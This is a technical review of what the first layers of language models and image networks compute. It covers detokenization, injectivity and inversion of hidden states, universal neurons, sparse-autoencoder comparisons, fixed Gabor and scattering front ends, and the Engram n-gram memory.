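A vector that identifies a word may also identify its tokens. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and a tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way each time, so anyone who knows the word and has the tokenizer can work out the tokens. A linear probe that reads the vector at "astern" could recover the previous token, "he", only if the vectors for all words with "he" in that position had something in common. We have no reason to expect that from the words' meanings.

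The repetition test in *From Tokens to Words* supports this reading, because Llama 2-7B had to produce the tokens in the right order from a single vector, without access to the original fragments. But the test worked best slightly before the layer where the probes do worst, so it does not settle what happens at layer 10.

An unusual split, however, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", cannot be inferred from the word alone. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, the late vectors for "po|or" and "poor" were nearly the same. The closer two such vectors are, the less evidence they contain that the word was split.

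### The proof that different inputs give different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that no information about the input text is lost. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. They proved that, with probability 1, no two different texts within a transformer language model's maximum length produce exactly the same final vector at the last token.

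A model with a single weight θ shows the idea. Suppose it turns token A into θ and token B into θ². The two outputs are equal only if θ is exactly 0 or 1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of landing on either. The proof for real transformers has the same form:

1. For two texts s and s′, the squared distance between their final vectors is a very smooth ("real-analytic") function of the weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume.
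2. It is not zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that separate the two texts, for example with an attention head that copies the first token at which they differ.
3. The number of possible pairs of texts is finite, so all the exceptions together still have no volume, and random starting weights almost surely avoid them.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights but cannot squeeze it into a set with no volume, so the result survives training.

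Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of texts in each of several models and found no pair that shared a vector. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without error. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one makes the model reproduce the observed vector at that position.

But SIPIT needs the vector at every position. For "Star Wars", it would identify "Star" from the vector at "Star", and would use the vector at "Wars" only to identify "Wars". Its success is good evidence that a vector still determines the current token once the earlier ones are known, but it does not show that anyone can recover "Star" from the vector at "Wars" alone. Nikolaou and colleagues say this is possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work.

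They conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right in the strict sense used in the proof, but that sense requires very little. For example, two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 255 can be stored as the single number a + √2 · b. No two pairs give the same sum, so nothing is lost. Yet (99, 0) gives 99 and (0, 70) gives about 98.995, and rounding to one decimal place makes them identical.

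The proof also covers untrained networks with random weights, so it does not describe anything a model learns. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend it to a model's output probabilities. If the extension is correct, even the next-word probabilities identify the entire prompt, and no layer discards anything by this standard.

### How much can be recovered in practice

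*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) refined the proof and examined its limits. The proof treats weights as having unlimited precision and does not cover common training practices such as clipping and low-precision updates. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no identical vectors at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding weights leaves the resulting vectors precise, while rounding activations can directly make two different vectors identical.

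Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, set a more practical test. He took the final vector at the last token of a text and trained a second network to reconstruct the whole text from it. These are the shares of tokens that the second network got right:

| Length of text | Llama, about 1 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 34.8% | 35.7% |
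| 64 tokens | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 tokens | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 tokens | 5.3% | 5.6% |

With 512 tokens, the vector of a small untrained transformer gave 4.7%, so the longest texts left hardly any usable trace in the trained models. Badger agrees that the vectors are unique, which he considers almost guaranteed for any finite collection of texts. But he counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with reasonable computation, which he sets at about 24 hours on one H100 processor.

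Like a probe, the second network in Badger's reconstruction may be too weak to recover information that is present. As a check, he applied the method to a transformer trained to reproduce its own input. The new network recovered 33.5% of the tokens, compared with 43.3% for the network originally trained with that transformer. The method therefore underestimates how much information is present, but it would probably have detected a large amount. The results come from the last layer and from texts much longer than a single word, so they do not measure the fading at layer 10.

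*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the gap between these findings to the difficulty of computing the one correct answer that the proof guarantees. For the question of erasure, whether the model's later layers can use the remaining information matters more. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes this as unresolved, because researchers do not yet know how the recoverable information relates to the directions a model uses for prediction.

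### Spelling a word that arrives as one token

Language models receive tokens without their letters, so spelling a word tests how well a model can recover those letters. GPT-4 still spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Its only mistake was "beckend" for "backend".

Some of this knowledge is in the embedding table. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the embeddings of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early transformer, contain enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. Hiraoka and Inui studied where the rest comes from in four newer models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 3-8B spelled 94.4% of its test tokens correctly, and Amber, the weakest, spelled 58.9%. Hiraoka and Inui's three-layer classifiers found the first letter in the embeddings much more easily than the later letters.

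They then applied the same kind of classifier to every layer while the models were spelling. In all models except Amber, accuracy rose at first, declined in the middle layers, and later recovered. In Llama 3-8B, the sharpest jump came a little less than halfway through the network, and by the last layers the classifiers identified the letters almost perfectly. A classifier's failure at one layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the information is lost there.

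The letters may not have stayed in the same vector all along, because later layers can also use attention to go back to the original token. Similarly, for split words, later layers could still use the vector at "Star" even if the vector at "Wars" retained nothing of "Star". The spelling tests used whole tokens, so they provide only indirect evidence about words the model has assembled.

### Counting what AlexNet keeps

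AlexNet's first layer produces more values than it receives, so the number of outputs alone does not force it to lose information about the image. Its filters move four pixels at a time, producing 96 outputs for every block of 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 pixel values. For an image 227 pixels on a side, the layer turns 154,587 values into 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400. It does compress each single window, but neighbouring windows share most of their pixels.

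The linear map therefore produces enough numbers to keep the whole image, but this doesn't guarantee that it does. 96 copies of one filter would produce just as many numbers without keeping the whole image. Trained filters differ from one another, but the networks that Chowers and Weiss measured responded weakly to the finest and the most gradual patterns (their whitening is only partial), so these patterns can easily be lost in noise.

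The non-linear step then sets all negative responses to zero. This loss is exact, unlike the near-collisions in language models, but pairs of filters with opposite signs avoid it, because

x = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0)

If AlexNet's 96 filters formed 48 perfect pairs, they would pass on 48 signed numbers for every 48 pixel values, which is just enough. Real filters are unlikely to pair up this way. AlexNet then applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood of 3 × 3 positions and moves two positions at a time. That leaves 27 × 27 × 96 = 69,984 numbers, less than half as many as the image had. Pooling mostly discards the exact position of an edge within its neighbourhood, and later layers receive only the pooled output.

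"Erased" is a fair description of this pooling step, but too strong for the early blocks of Llama 2. In those blocks, the vector at the end of a word comes to represent the whole word, and the fragments become hard to recover from it. The vectors at earlier positions keep their own tokens in more readable form. The details most likely to be lost are those that the word itself does not determine, such as an unusual split or a capital letter, but the probes were not designed to isolate them.

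## What else do the first layers of language models do, and how alike are they across models?

In InceptionV1, edge detectors and colour-contrast units make up 85% of the first-layer filters. No comparable figure exists for detokenization (joining neighbouring tokens) in language models. Studies of GPT-2 small come closest, because its first block has only 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. They suggest that detokenization is one of several things the block does.

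### The twelve heads of GPT-2 small's first block

How much attention a token receives depends on where it stands and on which token it is. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, separates these two influences approximately:

α(i) = pos(i) · content(i) / Σ pos(j) · content(j)

Here pos(i) is the weight that position i would receive if every token were the same, and content(i) raises or lowers this weight according to the token at that position. For example, suppose three positions have pos values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and content values of 1, 4 and 1. The products are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.5. Dividing them by their sum, 1.9, gives weights of 0.11, 0.63 and 0.26. The middle token gets the most attention even though the last position has the highest pos value.

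The separation is not exact because GPT-2 rescales the sum of the token and position vectors before attention. For the six heads Gibson studied, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to different positions.

An informal classification in a forum post, which covers only this model, uses the same separation to sort all 12 heads:

| Heads | Where they attend | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
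| 3, 4, 7 | Mainly the previous five tokens | Recognising familiar n-grams |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Widely, with weights that fade over about 50 tokens | Summarising the context |
| 1, 5 | Earlier copies of the current token | Detecting repetition |
| 11 | Unclear | Unknown |

For heads 1, 4 and 7, this agrees with what Kamoda and colleagues found from the weights.

So only a quarter of the heads look suited to joining fragments. But we can't compare this quarter with the 85% for InceptionV1, because a count of heads doesn't measure how much each group contributes to the model's predictions. The three local heads might matter more than the other nine together.

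### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Gibson's paper focuses on the six heads that attend widely. Each one averages over so many tokens that the denominator in the formula stays nearly constant across texts with a similar mix of words. If we treat the tokens as independent random draws, the variance of the denominator is roughly proportional to Σ pos(i)², which is 1/5 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over five tokens and 1/50 for one that spreads it over 50.

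With a constant denominator, the six heads together add approximately

Σ pos(i) · c(n, token at i)

to the input of neuron n, where c(n, t) is a fixed contribution for each token t in the vocabulary. Word order affects this sum only because nearer tokens count for more. For example, if 50 tokens each have a weight of 0.02, five British spellings with a contribution of 2 each raise the neuron's input by 0.2, wherever they are among the 50.

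Gibson calculated the contributions from the model's weights, using a single "calibration text" to estimate the denominators. The current token was always "the", at the position halfway through GPT-2's maximum text length. For each neuron, Gibson took the 20th largest contribution in absolute value and kept the neurons where this value exceeded a threshold.

One example, neuron 704, seems to separate Commonwealth English from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "colour", "London" and "BBC" raise its input, while "color", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. It had not activated on the calibration text, so Gibson found it from the weights and not from an example of British writing. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or computer code.

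The paper reports hundreds of such neurons. But Gibson set the threshold to accept at least 100, so we can't infer from the count what share of the 3,072 neurons mainly respond to context.

Gibson checked the approximation against the six heads' true contributions on 1,000 web texts and found a median correlation of 0.95. The approximation was less accurate for texts with an unusual share of very common words, such as the Bible, where it systematically underestimated the contributions. The test confirms what the heads pass to the neurons, but not how later blocks use the neurons. Gibson's analysis doesn't cover models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama 2, where position and content are harder to separate.

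Even the first block of a language model can pick up the general subject or style of a text, because attention is not limited to a small window. The first layer of AlexNet could not do anything similar, because a window of 11 × 11 pixels is too small to show whether a photograph was taken in a city or a forest.

### How local are the early layers?

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested the hypothesis that roughly the first 10 to 20% of layers mostly process nearby tokens, and that text more than about 10 tokens back becomes important only in later layers. They thought this plausible because a fragment such as "iens" is misleading by itself, so it would make sense for a model to assemble words before relating them to distant text.

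They ran a model on varied texts from the Pile and recorded the residual stream at a token. They then ran the model again on only the last few tokens and compared the two vectors by cosine similarity. If a layer uses only nearby tokens, removing the earlier ones should not change its output.

Before comparing the vectors, the researchers subtracted the average vector over all tokens. Residual streams often share a large component, which makes any two of them look alike. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

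With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in the early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually over about the first ten layers, levelled off, and rose again in the last layer. But it was below 1 even at the start, and ten tokens of context usually did not bring it close to 1. The team therefore called the pattern a "soft specialisation".

Early vectors might also have been similar simply because each layer changes the stream only slightly, so the current token still dominates. To rule this out, the researchers kept only the current token and a start-of-text marker. Even after the first block, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, so the neighbouring tokens must already have had a considerable effect on the stream.

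The results also differed between kinds of token. After the first block, with ten tokens of context, the researchers found:

- The similarity was extremely high for tokens made of letters, apart from a short list of very common words.
- It was noticeably lower for the common words on that list, such as "the", "of" and "it", and for miscellaneous tokens.
- It was lower still for full stops, commas and line breaks.

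The team guesses that the model needs to join fragments before it can do much else with them, while common words and punctuation are clear enough for it to start on the wider context immediately. The model might also use pronouns to collect information about the person they refer to, and commas to summarise the clause before them. The researchers did not test these explanations. Their first group contains whole words such as "fish" as well as fragments, so the high similarity isn't specific to tokens that need joining.

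The low similarity for punctuation may come partly from cutting the text. Models sometimes use an early full stop or line break as a "resting position", which attention heads attend to when their output isn't needed, and its vector becomes very large. Cutting the text can turn an ordinary full stop into a resting position.

Gibson's six wide-ranging heads may be compatible with mostly local early layers. Gibson analysed them at the token "the", and Google DeepMind also found more influence from distant text at common words. A small change to the stream can also carry useful information without much effect on the similarity, because the test measures how much of the stream depends on distant text, not how important that part is. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.995, although later blocks could use the second number to recognise that the text is in British English.

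### Neurons that recur across seeds

These results describe particular trained models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked whether the same neurons would appear if training started from different random weights. They compared five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different seeds, and repeated the comparison with GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. They varied only the seed because they expected other changes, such as a new architecture, to reduce the similarity further.

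They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and searched each of the other four models for the neuron with the most similar activations. The score for neuron i in the first model is

excess(i) = average over the other models of [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ′(i, j)]

where ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations and each maximum covers all the candidates in the other model. For ρ′, the researchers mixed the neurons of each layer with random weights, which approximates a rotation. This baseline is necessary because the best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 and the mixed versions reach 0.2, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and they acknowledged that there is no principled place to draw this line.

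In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, a little over 1%, passed the test for universality. The share was 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons. But Pythia 160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so size can't explain the difference between those two. They do differ in training data and position encoding.

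Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families, and several of these were concentrated at a particular depth:

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One particular word or word fragment | First two blocks |
| Position | The token's place in the text | First three blocks |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Fifth to seventh blocks |
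| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular depth |

The single-token family was the most common. It includes neurons that respond most strongly to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) similarly states that early features often concern properties of words, such as their first letters.

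Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons for single tokens extend the embedding table, which already gives each token its own vector. A common word such as "on" has four tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, because it can appear with or without a capital letter and with or without a preceding space. The neurons can group these tokens together or treat them differently. Some also respond differently to "an" as a word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "gigantism". That distinction is related to detokenization, because the model has to detect whether a fragment belongs to a longer word.

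None of these families consists of neurons for particular joined words. This could be because such neurons are rarely universal, but the method would probably have missed many of them anyway. The tests that Gurnee and colleagues describe check for properties of the current token, the previous token, position, grammar and topic, not for particular pairs of tokens. Models also spread the identity of a phrase over several neurons, so two models could both detect "social security" without sharing a neuron for it.

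The neurons whose activations were most similar across models tended to be at similar depths. So the division of work between early and late layers seems more consistent across models than the individual neurons are.

### How the share depends on training and on the threshold

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training, comparing the models in pairs on 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. Raising the threshold for counting a neuron as universal from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the final share almost fivefold, from 11.33% to 2.41%.

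Over 80% of the universal neurons at one point in training were still universal at the next. They were most stable in the late layers, fairly stable in the earliest ones, and least stable from about the third to the sixth block.

Setting all the universal neurons in one layer to zero made the model's predictions much worse than zeroing all the other neurons did, even though the others are far more numerous. The effect was by far the largest in the first block. This suggests that the few early neurons that recur across models are also important. But Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons typically have unusually large weights, so removing them takes away more signal per neuron. Separating these two explanations would require comparing universal neurons with others that have similarly large weights.

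Coarser comparisons show more agreement between models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied small two-layer models with four different seeds and measured how strongly each attention head was related to different kinds of text pattern. The paper describes an "astonishing degree of universality" in the models' large-scale structure, meaning how whole groups of patterns are arranged. This arrangement can be the same even if no two heads or neurons match exactly.

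### Comparing features found by sparse autoencoders

One neuron can respond to many unrelated things, so two models might have the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used on InceptionV1, are one way to compare the models' features instead of their neurons.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. It pairs each feature in one model with the feature in the other that activates most similarly, then compares the directions of the two sets of paired features. Its main measure, SVCCA, measures how well linear transformations can align the two sets, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. Randomly paired features serve as a baseline.

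The middle layers were the most similar. For example, layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195 for the same layers. Scores were much lower in the early layers, and the first block (layer 0) was never statistically significantly similar to any layer of the other model.

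This looks like the reverse of vision, where the first layer is the standard example of universality. Lan and colleagues suggest that layer 0 may have few meaningful features to compare. But there are other possible explanations:

- They removed features that responded most to punctuation, spaces and line breaks, because these lowered the scores. After all their filters, typically about 20% of the pairs remained. Features for punctuation and line breaks could be an important part of what the first block computes.
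- SVCCA compares the arrangement of features, not the list. Two models could both have features for "fish" and "iens" but place them in unrelated directions. Lan and colleagues themselves mention that paired features with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.
- The result depends on the autoencoder. When they trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same Pythia model, the average score for matching layers was 0.376. If the method fully recovered the features of the model, this score should have been close to 1.

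*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that some autoencoder features in GPT-2 reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a new seed, while others rarely do. The unstable features tend to respond to rare details of how words are written. They still lie in a region of the model's activity that does reappear, so the autoencoders seem to divide the same information in different ways. Such features could make early layers especially hard to compare across models. If early layers contain many of them, a search for matching pairs of features will underestimate what the models have in common.

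Similar features also don't always show that models learned similar things. Lan and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, and that these features often respond to a single token. Two models might therefore both appear to have a feature for "fish" just because the word is in the text. But when Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia 70M with a copy in which they had randomised all the weights except the embedding table, they found very little similarity. The higher scores in the middle layers therefore reflect something the models learned.

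Newer methods, such as *SharedSAE* (2026), use one feature dictionary for several language models instead of matching separate sets of features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated states from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 into a common space, then trained a single autoencoder with 32,768 features on them. The shared autoencoder did 93.8 to 98.8% as well as separate ones on the paper's measure of how well a model still works with reconstructed states. Researchers could apply this method to one early block at a time to see which features several models use there, but they would still have to check how much of the similarity came from the translation.

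### Why the vision and language results are hard to compare

The energy profiles of VGG11's first layer had correlations of up to 0.99 between seeds, while only 1 to 5% of GPT-2 and Pythia neurons were universal. We can't use these figures to judge whether first layers are more alike in vision than in language, because the 1 to 5% is a share of the neurons in the whole model, not just the early blocks, and only one of the two measures is affected by rotation.

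Rotating a layer's filters into one another leaves its energy profile unchanged, so the original and rotated layers have a profile correlation of 1. Their excess correlation would be close to 0, because that measure subtracts the correlation obtained with a randomly mixed layer.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four kinds of universality, and the available results concern different ones:

- Functional universality means that two networks, or parts of them, give the same outputs for the same inputs.
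- Algorithmic universality means that they reach the output through the same steps. The twelve-model comparison of word assembly, which found the same two steps in every model, is evidence of this kind.
- Representational universality means that their internal states contain similar information. Energy profiles and SVCCA scores are closest to this.
- Implementation universality means that individual components do the same specialised job. The share of universal neurons measures this.

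Earlier studies of whole networks, mostly in vision, also reached different conclusions about similarity depending on the level at which they compared the networks. According to Gurnee and colleagues, some studies found very low similarity between networks trained from different random starts. Others found that such networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but represent them with different units. Still others found that the first part of one network can be connected to the rest of another with little loss in performance.

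To compare the two directly, researchers could show the same photographs to image networks with different seeds and calculate the excess correlation for their first-layer filters, then do the same calculation for each early block of language models that share a tokenizer. Any difference might still come from the size of the task. A few dozen edge and colour filters can cover most of what appears in a small patch of an image, while a language model has to recognise many thousands of words and phrases with a few thousand neurons per block, so there are many more ways to divide them among the neurons.

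## What happens when the first-layer work is fixed in advance or removed?

Finding the same filters or neurons in many networks shows what training tends to produce. Replacing them tests whether the networks need them. The test is fairest when the replacement is made before training, because the later layers of a trained network have already learned to rely on the original filters or neurons.

Most of the vision experiments fix the first layer before training. Deep VGG networks learned CIFAR-10 on top of frozen random filters, which suggests that trained first filters are not necessary for small photographs. Researchers have also forced the first layer to contain Gabor filters, which tests whether the usual filters are sufficient. In language models, researchers have mostly deleted layers after training or added a component that could take over part of the first layers' work.

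### Gabor filters that never change

Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017), in *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to save energy by training fewer weights. Their main test used a small network with two convolutional layers to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They filled the first layer with six Gabor filters of 5 × 5 pixels, at angles 30 degrees apart, and never updated them. In other versions they also fixed half or all of the second layer. The ordinary network classified 99.09% of the digits correctly.

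| First layer | Second layer | Accuracy lost | Training energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gabor | Trained | 0.62 points | 20.7% |
| Fixed Gabor | Half fixed, half trained | 1.14 points | 34.5% |
| Fixed Gabor | Fixed Gabor | 5.85 points | 48.3% |

Fixing only the first layer lowers accuracy by 0.62 points, which raises the error rate from 0.91% to 1.53%, or about two thirds more mistakes. Fixing both layers makes the error rate more than seven times as high. Six standard edge filters are therefore a usable first layer for digits, but the second layer needs to learn combinations that suit the task.

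### Gabor filters with adjustable settings

A less drastic restriction requires each filter to remain a Gabor function but lets training adjust the function's settings. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* used this restriction in several older image networks. Training set the width, wavelength, phase and strength of each filter, and the design included rotated copies of it. The layer applied every filter to each input channel separately, and a trained 1 × 1 convolution then mixed the results.

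The study was mainly about adversarial attacks, which make very small changes to an image's pixels, chosen to make the network fail. In the table, an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range. Each cell gives the standard network's accuracy, followed by the Gabor version's.

| Network and images | Layers replaced | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
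|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, house numbers | 1 | 96.62% → 96.70% | 1.02% → 1.03% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 46.48% → 45.15% | 4.80% → 7.71% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 92.03% → 91.35% | 23.63% → 30.11% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 67.54% → 64.49% | 18.46% → 25.82% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 3 | 71.20% → 68.90% | 2.95% → 2.24% |

The networks lost little ordinary accuracy, which supports the idea that Gabor shapes are sufficient. Alekseev and Bobe had already reported that AlexNet can reach its usual accuracy on ImageNet with Gabor functions in the first layer.

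The gains in accuracy under attack are less convincing as evidence about first layers. They disappeared on ImageNet, the largest dataset, where the Gabor version started from pretrained weights to save computation. The biggest gains came from VGG16, where the researchers replaced three layers. Replacing only the first layer of VGG16 on CIFAR-100, with the same settings as in the final network, raised accuracy under attack from 18.46% to 20.05%. Most of the improvement came with the second and third layers, which brought accuracy to 25.82%.

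It is also doubtful that edge detection causes the robustness. The researchers explained the gains with the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

holds for all inputs x and y. If a layer has L = 2, a change to the image can at most double in size on its way through. The researchers added a term to the training objective that lowers this limit by narrowing the bell curve of each filter. In LeNet, a small network for MNIST, the curves became so narrow that every filter consisted of a single point. Such a filter copies the image instead of detecting edges. Yet accuracy under a strong attack rose to 22.69%, compared with 7.94% for ordinary Gabor filters and 4.39% for the standard network.

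### A fixed model of the visual cortex

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, built a first stage from measurements of real neurons. They had compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques. Networks whose internal responses better predicted those of the neurons tended to be more accurate under very weak attacks (a correlation of 0.85).

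A correlation like this could have many causes, so they made the resemblance part of the design. Their VOneNets replace the first block of an existing network with a front end that has no trained filters:

1. It applies 512 Gabor filters, with orientations, sizes and frequencies drawn at random from the ranges found in monkeys. Each filter sees only one colour channel.
2. Half the channels imitate simple cells and set negative responses to zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two filters a quarter of a wave apart by adding their squared responses. An edge might give responses of 3 and 4, and after a small shift 5 and 0. Both add up to 25, so the result doesn't depend on the exact position of the edge.
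3. It adds random noise to each channel, with a variance equal to the response, because real neurons also respond differently each time. The noise stays on after training.

A trained 1 × 1 convolution then reduces the channels to the number that the rest of the network expects.

Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs stayed largely intact. On a combined test of attacks and common corruptions such as blur, the ResNet50 version beat the ordinary ResNet50 by about 18 percentage points and the best competing defence by 3.3. Most of the advantage came from higher accuracy on attacked images. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review, which summarised the reviewers' opinions, described the model as only "marginally more robust to image distortions".

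The attacks on VOneNets were also much weaker than those in the Gabor-layer study. Where they limited the change to each pixel, the limit was at most 1/255 of the brightness range, an eighth of the limit in the table above. Stronger attacks eventually reduced the accuracy of VOneNets to 0%.

Dapello and colleagues found that the noise accounted for much but not all of the protection against attacks. Much of the benefit remained when they switched the noise off during the attack, so training with noise must have changed the later layers too. The front end differs from an ordinary first layer in its filters, its complex cells and its noise, so we can't tell from the overall result how much the fixed Gabor filters contributed.

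Later results are mixed. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) built a front end that models the stages of vision before the cortex. It improved robustness to corruptions by 12.3% relative to a standard network, and by 18.5% with the cortex model added behind it, but slightly reduced accuracy on normal images. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found no significant benefit from the cortex model in an AlexNet trained on blurred images. The researchers had expected the cortex model's mixture of coarse and fine filters to help the network recognise filtered images and whole shapes as people do.

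### Scattering transforms

Scattering transforms, which Stéphane Mallat and colleagues developed from about 2010, fix more than one layer. They use wavelets, which are small waves much like Gabor filters. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ is a blurring filter and ∗ means convolution, the transform of an image x consists of

- x ∗ φ, the blurred image;
- |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ, the average strength of each wave pattern in each region;
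- ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ, how that strength varies within the region.

The bars denote the combined size of two responses a quarter of a wave apart. For responses of 3 and 4, this is √(9 + 16) = 5, the square root of the complex-cell value. Blurring makes the output insensitive to small shifts, and the last line recovers some of the detail that blurring removes.

In 2017, Edouard Oyallon and colleagues put a scattering transform in front of a ResNet with 10 trained layers. The correct category was not among the network's five best guesses for 11.4% of ImageNet photographs, an error rate comparable to that of an ordinary 18-layer ResNet (ResNet-18). John Zarka and colleagues later matched ResNet-18's accuracy using a network that kept all its wavelets fixed and learned only how to combine channels. This agrees with Guth and Ménard's finding that a few standard spatial patterns are enough if the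 network can still learn how to combine them.

These networks show that a convolutional network can classify photographs well without learning its own edge filters. They are now mainly of historical interest, since none competes with current image models.

### Deleting layers from a finished language model

A small set of fixed filters cannot replace word assembly, so researchers have started by deleting layers. In 2024, Vedang Lad and colleagues removed single layers from trained language models, or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token accuracy. Changes to the early and final layers did the most harm, while changes to the middle layers did little.

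Lad and colleagues used this pattern to propose four stages of processing, of which detokenization is the earliest. The sensitivity of the early layers fits that proposal but is weak evidence for it, because deleting them would do much the same damage if they did something other than joining tokens into words. Deleting the first block leaves the second with bare embeddings, which changes the input to every later block. A middle block makes a smaller change to a residual stream that already contains the output of many earlier blocks.

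### Engram, a lookup table for token combinations

A better test would train a model that has another way to recognise familiar combinations. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, built such a model, although their aim was better performance. Their component, Engram, works as follows:

1. **Merge equivalent tokens.** "Apple" and " apple" (with a space in front) have different numbers in the vocabulary but get the same number here. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
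2. **Hash the last two and the last three tokens.** Roughly 100,000 tokens allow 10 billion pairs, far too many to give each its own row in a table. A hash function turns each combination into a row number by fixed arithmetic, so different combinations sometimes share a row.
3. **Look up the vectors.** The large models use eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table, and join the 16 results into one memory vector e.
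4. **Compare the memory with the context.** The model computes a gate α between 0 and 1 from e and the current residual stream h.
5. **Add the result to the stream.** The model multiplies a transformed version of e by α and adds it, after a small convolution over nearby positions. Attention and the MLP follow as usual.

A simplified hash shows why several tables help. Suppose a table has 11 rows, and the row for tokens a and b is the remainder when 3a + 5b is divided by 11. Tokens 12 and 7 give 71, which leaves 5. Tokens 1 and 7 give 38, which also leaves 5, so the pairs collide. In a second table with 13 rows, the remainders are 6 and 12, so the model can tell the pairs apart.

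The gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(Ke) / √d)

where K is a learned matrix, d is the length of the vectors, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with e here the usual constant 2.718. A score of 2 gives α = 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The lookup always returns the same vector for the same tokens, so the gate lets the model ignore it after a collision or when a phrase has an unusual meaning.

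Earlier systems also gave models vectors for n-grams. OverEncoding averages them with the ordinary token embedding before the first block, and SCONE computes them with an additional model. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Engram improved more than OverEncoding as the n-gram tables grew.

### The comparison at 26.7 billion parameters

The main comparison used mixture-of-experts models, in which most blocks contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The baseline had 72 experts per block. The Engram version had 55 and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter memory in layers 2 and 15 of 30. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total and used 3.8 billion for each token. They trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

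| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
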